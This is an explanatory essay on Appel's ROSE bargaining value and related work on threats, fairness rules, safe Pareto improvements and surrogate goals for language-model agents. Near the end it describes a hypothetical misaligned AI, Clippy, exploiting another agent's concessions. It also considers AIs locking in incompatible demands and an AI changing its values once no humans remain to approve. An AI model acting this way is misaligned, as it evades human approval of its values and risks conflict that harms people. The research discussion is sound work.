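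Write U₁ and U₂ for the players' payoffs before any money changes hands. In general, player 2 gets

max U₂,

and player 1 gets the rest of the best total,

max (U₁ + U₂) − max U₂.

A rule that uses player 2's selfish choice as the fallback and splits the gain equally is not continuous. It gives (440, 240) here. If player 2 could make only $79.99 at the beach, the selfish choice would be the airport, leaving nothing to gain, and the payoffs would be (600, 80). At $80.01, the selfish choice would be the beach, and the payoffs would be about (450, 230). This two-cent difference in player 2's earnings at the beach would cost player 1 about $150, compared with one cent under Appel's rule.

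Appel proves that no other rule for these one-sided games satisfies five axioms. Two are Pareto optimality and threat resistance, and the others are:

- Maximin dominance: both players get at least their maximin values.
- Redundancy: adding a copy of an existing option changes nothing.
- Monotonicity for player 2: an extra option never lowers player 2's payoff.

The last of these is a limited version of the axiom Appel rejected. It is more plausible here because player 1 can respond to player 2's extra options only by paying. With the permanent stall, the proof goes as follows.

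1. Start with a different game, in which player 2 can either press a special button that pays out (580, 100) or go to the airport, for (600, 80). Player 1 gets at least 580 either way, and player 2 can guarantee 100. The best total is 680, so the solution must be (580, 100).
2. Give player 2 free buttons that destroy any amount of either player's payoff, up to some high limit. By threat resistance, the solution is still (580, 100).
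3. Let player 2 go to the beach, for (300, 100). Player 2 could already produce these payoffs by pressing the special button and destroying 280 of player 1's payoff. The beach is therefore a redundant option, and the solution stays the same.
4. Take away the special button and the destructive ones, which leaves the original game. Player 2 has lost options, so by monotonicity player 2 gets at most 100. But player 2 can still guarantee 100 at the beach, so player 2 gets exactly 100. By Pareto optimality, player 1 gets the other 580.

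The argument works for any one-sided game. Any option the first step leaves out gives player 1 less than the proposed payoff and gives player 2 at most max U₂, so player 2 can always imitate it with the destructive buttons.

The CoCo value satisfies all of these axioms except threat resistance, so that axiom accounts for the whole gap between (440, 240) and (580, 100). The third step treats spoiling player 1's trade by moving to the beach as equivalent to spoiling it with a button, even though player 2 has no button in the original game and would go to the beach out of ordinary self-interest. A rule that ignores the button must therefore also ignore the $300 that player 2's presence costs player 1, and compensate player 2 only for the $20 player 2 gives up.

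One reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit under this rule. If the bread is already baked and the baker can only hand it over or throw it away, a customer has to pay only a cent. The reader suggested that the baker phone the customer before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, a customer who is sure to want the bread would commit to paying $1.01. This covers the baker's costs but leaves almost no profit, because the player who can only pay keeps nearly all the surplus.

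### Taking turns at going first

When both players have moves, Appel considers two cases, one with each player going first. The player with initiative moves first, and the opponent replies by maximising their own payoff. The opponent could instead announce a policy for how to reply, the first player could respond with a policy about policies, and so on. Appel argues that at these higher levels, players tend to converge on hurting the other side as badly as possible unless it gives in. Appel stops at the lowest level because it seems to be the only one where neither player is trying to extort the other.

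Once player 1 has picked a strategy, player 1 can only pay, as in the one-sided case. The most that player 1 can extract by moving first is therefore

S₁ = max over player 1's strategies of [max (U₁ + U₂) − max U₂],

where both maxima inside the brackets are over player 2's replies. S₂ is the same with the players swapped. In the original hot-dog game, where both sellers can choose their location, the amounts are:

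| First mover | Goes to | Best total after the reply | Most the other can earn alone | First mover extracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Airport | 440 | 200 | 240 |
| Player 1 | Beach | 680 | 100 | 580 |
| Player 2 | Airport | 680 | 600 | 80 |
| Player 2 | Beach | 440 | 300 | 140 |

Choosing a location at random does not help either seller, so S₁ = 580 and S₂ = 140.

Moving first does not always lead to the best total. If player 2 has initiative, player 2 takes the beach and pays player 1 $60 to work at the airport, and together they make only $440. Player 1 can then propose a better deal in which they swap places, player 2 still gets $140 (and a cent), and player 1 keeps the other $540. In general, if T is the best total in the game, the player without initiative gets T minus whatever the first mover could extract.

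The ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction, is the average over the two orders. Player 1 gets S₁ with initiative and T − S₂ without it, so the average is

T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2,

and player 2 gets T/2 + (S₂ − S₁)/2. For the hot-dog sellers, this is

(340, 340) + (220, −220) = (560, 120).

The formula has the same form as the CoCo value, but it replaces the zero-sum contest with a comparison of how much each player could extract by going first.

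When players randomise, the player who replies can see the probabilities the first mover has chosen, but not the resulting move. Appel credits Alex Mennen with an example that shows why this matters. Alice and Bob play matching pennies, and Alice wins $1 if their calls match, but she can also pass and win 50 cents. If the second player could see the first player's call, Alice would get 50 cents by going first and $1 by going second, an average of 75 cents, although her maximin value is only 50 cents. If the second player sees only the probabilities, Alice gets 50 cents in either order.

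Player 1's $200 button doesn't change the ROSE value, which is (560, 120) with or without it. If player 1 goes to the beach and presses the button, the best total falls from 680 to 480 and the most player 2 can earn falls from 100 to −100, so the difference is still 580. S₂ stays at 140 because player 1 gains nothing by pressing the button in reply to player 2. However, threats that punish only some of player 2's replies can still benefit player 1.

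Appel regards the two-player formula as a natural extension of the one-sided case, but was not entirely satisfied with the axioms needed to prove it unique. The formula also isn't especially favorable to the weaker player. Player 2 gets $120, half the original CoCo value, while the CoCo value would give Player 2 $140 even against the $200 button.

Giving up monotonicity also has a drawback. In chicken, the ROSE value gives each driver $6 when both cars have steering wheels. If one car has none, its driver gets $7 and the other gets $2, as Appel thought a sensible opponent would allow. A driver who can secretly remove the wheel beforehand therefore gains $1 by doing so, while the best total falls from $12 to $9. Under the CoCo value, the same driver would lose $1.50.

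## How far the ROSE value extends, and where it fails

The CoCo value extends to larger groups by treating each coalition and its opponents as two big players, then putting the results into the Shapley formula. Appel tried the same approach with the two-player ROSE value and found that the resulting extension can give a player less than they could guarantee alone.

### A bomb in the house

In Appel's example, several people share a house with a bomb, which counts as a player. The bomb explodes unless someone puts a dollar into it. Before any payments, its payoff is 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so it can guarantee itself 0 by exploding. An explosion would also leave every housemate with 0, whereas each could otherwise have far more than a dollar.

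Suppose the players join a coalition in random order. If the bomb joins after at least one housemate and before at least one other, responsibility for covering its dollar passes from the players still outside to the coalition. The coalition's value falls by 1, so the bomb's marginal contribution is −1. If the bomb joins first or last, its contribution is 0. With nine housemates, it joins somewhere in the middle eight times out of ten, so its Shapley payoff is −$0.80. The housemates therefore give it only 20 cents of the dollar it needs, and it explodes.

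Appel's repair gives up on coalitions as big players. Instead, it ranks all the players by initiative, works out what each can extract from that position, and averages over every possible ranking. With Alice first, Bob second and Carol third, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Once the others have moved, Carol can choose whatever is best for her. Anyone who wants her to do something else must pay her at least that much.
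2. Once Alice has moved, Bob can pay Carol her price to do what is best for the two of them together, and keep the rest. That sets Bob's price.
3. Alice chooses the move that leaves her the most after paying both prices.
4. Bob points out that he and Alice could do better by choosing their moves jointly. He guarantees Alice her amount and keeps whatever else the pair can extract from Carol.
5. Carol guarantees Alice and Bob their amounts, proposes the plan with the best total and keeps the remainder.

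In a house with the bomb and two people who each have $100 at stake, the bomb gets exactly 0 in all six orderings of the three players, and the two people average $99.50 each. The Shapley version would give the bomb −$0.33.

### What Appel proves about the general version

Appel proves that the ROSE value always achieves the best available total and gives every player at least their maximin value. It is continuous and threat-resistant for any number of players. It also keeps several features of the Shapley value, including that identical players get the same payoff and that the value of two unrelated games combined is the sum of their separate values.

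More strangely, the ROSE value never gives anyone more than the best payoff they could have had before any payments. The bomb's best payoff is 0, which is also its maximin value, so it must get exactly 0 in a house of any size. But the official who can license one of two $6 million projects also gets nothing, because the official earns nothing from either licence unless someone pays for it. The ROSE value gives each applicant $3 million, while the Shapley value gave the official $4 million.

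This is a larger version of the problem of the baker with unsold bread. The baker can recover costs by making a deal before baking, even if the customer is unsure. A customer with a 50% chance of wanting the loaf can promise to pay $2.02 only if they want it, which covers the $1 of ingredients on average. The official has no costs to recover, so an earlier deal would not help. That may be welcome when the payment would be a bribe, but the rule treats a rare and useful skill the same way if using it costs nothing. Appel was not sure how to interpret this property.

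It also makes it harder to extend ROSE to games without money. The test for a ROSE equilibrium is the same as for a CoCo equilibrium, except that it uses the ROSE value. Appel used a fixed-point argument to prove a general theorem about when such equilibria must exist. One condition is that a player whose weight is zero must still get a positive number of coins. Dividing those coins by a tiny weight then gives a huge utility, which rules out equilibria with weights near zero. Under ROSE, a player's cap shrinks along with their weight, so the coins can shrink to zero too. Appel hoped to salvage the proof, but has not shown that every game has a ROSE equilibrium.

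### ROSE points

In a two-player bargaining game, the condition for an equilibrium is simple. As before, let m₁ and m₂ be the most each player can get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. If player 1 has initiative, player 1 can insist on m₁, which is worth a₁m₁ coins, and player 2 can likewise insist on a₂m₂. Putting these amounts into the ROSE formula shows that an agreement (x₁, x₂) is a ROSE point when

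a₁(m₁ − x₁) = a₂(m₂ − x₂),

with both weights positive. The Nash solution equalises the players' gains over disagreement, measured in coins. A ROSE point equalises how far they fall short of their best cases.

In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1), each player's best possible payoff is 1, and the weights along the frontier are 2 and 1. Solving 2(1 − x₁) = 1 − x₂ along the frontier gives the ROSE point (3/4, 1/2), whereas the Nash solution is (1/2, 1). The players would also get the ROSE payoffs on average if they flipped a coin to decide who chooses the deal.

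The two solutions respond very differently when the disagreement point moves:

| Disagreement point | Nash | ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| (0, −100) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| (0.7, 0) | (0.85, 0.3) | (0.85, 0.3) |

In the third row, a breakdown in talks is now disastrous for player 2, and the Nash solution gives player 1 everything, but the ROSE point doesn't move. Appel says that if you have settled on a deal and then learn that sharks will eat you if talks fail, you should change nothing. The exception is when the old disagreement point was limiting what the other side could ask for. In the last row, player 1 gets 0.7 if talks fail, so player 2 can no longer ask for a payoff of 1, and the ROSE point shifts in player 1's favour.

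Every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as the coin flip. Suppose player 1 wins the flip and takes m₁, leaving player 2 with p₂. Because the ROSE point maximises the weighted total, moving from it to player 1's favourite loses player 2 at least as many coins as player 1 gains. Player 1 gains a₁(m₁ − x₁), which equals a₂(m₂ − x₂). So x₂ is at least as far above p₂ as it is below m₂, which makes it at least player 2's average from the flip. The same argument works for player 1. The Nash solution does not guarantee this, and in the triangle it gives player 1 only 1/2, compared with 3/4 from the flip.

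ROSE removes the reward for making disagreement worse for the other side, but relying on best cases makes it more vulnerable to padding, because it increases the reward for inventing outrageous demands. If the only deal is (1/2, 1) and player 1 invents the deal (1, 0), player 1 gains 1/4 under ROSE and player 2 loses 1/2. Both changes are larger than under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

### When there are several ROSE points

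A bargaining game has one Nash solution but may have several ROSE points. As we move along the frontier in player 1's favour, player 1's shortfall gets smaller, but each unit of it becomes worth more coins. The shortfall's total value in coins can therefore rise or fall, so the players' shortfalls can balance at more than one point. Nash instead compares gains over the disagreement point, and player 1's gain grows as each unit of it becomes worth more coins, so the gains balance only once.

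For example, suppose the set of available payoffs has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (3/4, 3/4) and (0, 1), with disagreement at (0, 0). There are three ROSE points: (1/2, 5/6), (3/4, 3/4) and (5/6, 1/2). Player 1 prefers the last and player 2 the first, so they have another bargaining problem over which point to choose.

When a game has several ROSE points, Appel suggests bargaining again over which to choose. The players first agree that neither will get less than at their worst ROSE point. In this game, that raises the disagreement point to (1/2, 1/2), and the new ROSE points are (2/3, 7/9), (3/4, 3/4) and (7/9, 2/3). The range of possible payoffs for each player shrinks from 1/3 to 1/9, and another round reduces it to 1/27. The process converges to (3/4, 3/4) here, but Appel has not proved that it always works. A reader objected that an obstinate player could still threaten to ruin the whole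 deal over the small difference that remains. Appel replied that players could stop after ten rounds or so, when they have little left to lose, and could at least act so that an obstinate opponent doesn't profit.

### Threats that spoil only some replies

Threat resistance covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the other player does. Such a button lowers the best total payoff and the other player's best payoff by the same amount. A conditional threat, whose damage depends on what the other player does, can lower that player's best payoff without lowering the best total.

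Suppose player 1, the first hot-dog seller, gets a device that ruins player 2's business at the beach but not at the airport. Without the device, if player 1 moved first and took the beach, player 2 could earn $100 by going there too. With it, player 2's best option is the airport, for $80. The best total is still $680, so player 1 can extract $600 instead of $580, and the ROSE value moves from (560, 120) to (570, 110).

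Player 1 gains no more than this, even if the device could cost player 2 a million dollars at the beach. A first mover can never extract more than their own best payoff in the table, which is $600 for player 1. The same device could change the CoCo value much more, raising player 1's payoff by $160, from $440 to $600. If player 2 had a similar device against player 1 at the beach, player 2 could extract $200 by going first, and the ROSE value would be (540, 140).

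One reader doubted that a bargaining solution should ignore all such moves. Suppose you could steal my gold, but I can defend my house and make stealing much worse for you. My defence spoils only some of your options, so it has the same form as a conditional threat. Yet it seems reasonable for it to improve my position. This suggests that a stronger version of threat resistance would need to distinguish defence from extortion, and the payoffs alone may not be enough to do that.

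Appel kept looking for one. In a comment on the fourth post, Diffractor announced a candidate that seemed to avoid the problem of conditional threats, then found that it didn't. Appel then found another that felt less contrived and provably avoided the problem, but wrote that it still needed a lot of work. Appel later wrote about other topics, including updateless decision theory, and had published no sequel on bargaining by December 2024.

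### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

The ROSE value can also be interpreted in terms of how agents might act when they disagree about fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than under a fair one. Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair, the other player thinks (11, 13) is fair, and you each get 8 if talks fail. Accepting (11, 13) would reward people for self-serving ideas of fairness, but you could accept (10, 11), because it gives the other player less than the 12 you consider fair and still leaves you both with more than 8.

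A later version of the rule uses probabilities. Suppose someone offers you $4 out of $10 and keeps $6, and you both get nothing if you refuse. If you think $5 each is fair, you accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so they would do better by offering you an even split. You expect about $3.33, whereas always refusing unfair offers would get you nothing.

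If both players use such a rule and make their penalties as mild as possible, each gets just under what the other considers fair. One commenter proposed dropping the penalty entirely. Another replied that a player's idea of fairness would then affect only the other player's payoff, so a slightly spiteful player could lower that payoff without reducing their own.

Appel applies this to the two orders of initiative. In the hot-dog game, the payoffs would be (580, 100) if player 1 went first, and player 1 treats $100 as player 2's fair payoff. They would be (540, 140) if player 2 went first, and player 2 treats $540 as player 1's fair payoff. If each player stops the other from getting more than this fair payoff, they end up at (540, 100), which is $40 short of the best total. Splitting the $40 equally gives the ROSE value, (560, 120). ROSE and the CoCo value both split the gain over a fallback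 equally, but the CoCo value's fallback comes from all-out conflict, while ROSE's comes from the players' two biased ideas of fairness.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises Yudkowsky's rule to several players by giving each a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

### Opponents who have already committed

The rule only deters opponents who take it into account. Suppose that in a game of chicken, each driver gets −100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the fair payoff is 2. Against a driver committed to going straight, the rule is to swerve about 97% of the time. Committing then yields slightly less than the fair payoff on average, but if the other driver does it anyway, there is about a 3% chance of a crash.

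DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that you can't count on opponents to respond in the right way, since they have as much reason to ignore your policy as you have to ignore theirs. Agents may also have met different opponents, or expect to meet different ones, so even highly capable agents need not converge on one procedure.

DiGiovanni also describes how an agent could rationally refuse to use Yudkowsky's procedure. In the example, Clippy, an AI with bad values, bargains with Friendly, a well-meaning one. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to a procedure that makes disagreement less harmful, Friendly may feel safe demanding more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but to check this promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded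 without the procedure.

Any bargaining solution, including ROSE, seems to have a serious limit. A good solution gives agents something to converge on, but it can't make them converge before they commit.

### Bargaining between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. Its April 2026 research agenda gives an example of how this could go wrong. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but the other might exploit that promise by demanding more.

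Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that early AIs might be bad at bargaining even if they are otherwise very capable, because the necessary skills don't automatically come with intelligence.

The agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off whatever they would originally have demanded. Usually the agents make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were as harmful as before. Unlike the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a safe Pareto improvement doesn't require the agents to agree on a fair split.

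*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. Besides daring or swerving, player 2 can concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede alone, since swerving is always better. Before playing, however, the players can sign a binding agreement to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips determine what they do and who pays whom.

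| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a 5/12 chance of crashing and a 7/12 chance of both swerving. Each original payoff v becomes v/2 + 2.5, so the strategic situation is the same, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the players will choose as before. Nobody is worse off in any row, and the players never have to agree on who should swerve.

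Another approach is to give an AI a surrogate goal, which redirects threats towards something harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, consider someone who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking your business. If your AI agent cares as much about that person burning $100 as about the adverts, they can threaten to burn the money instead. The threat is as likely to work as before, but carrying it out no longer hurts you. Threat resistance, by contrast, is supposed to remove the incentive to make threats.

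Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models would respond to surrogate and ordinary threats in the same way. Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning, for which they used GPT-3.5, now an old model. It also worked much less well than splitting the task into three prompts, which had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. However, the models could only give in or refuse, so the experiments don't show how such an agent would fare in open-ended negotiations.

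Agents may also start with higher demands if they expect a safe Pareto improvement to make any conflict less harmful, and their counterparts may refuse to take part for that reason, as Clippy did. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying what conditions would prevent this. One possibility is that an AI has to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets its demands has a stake in the threats that follow. But if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval as a safety measure, it can no longer adopt a surrogate goal once a war between AIs has killed everyone who could approve.
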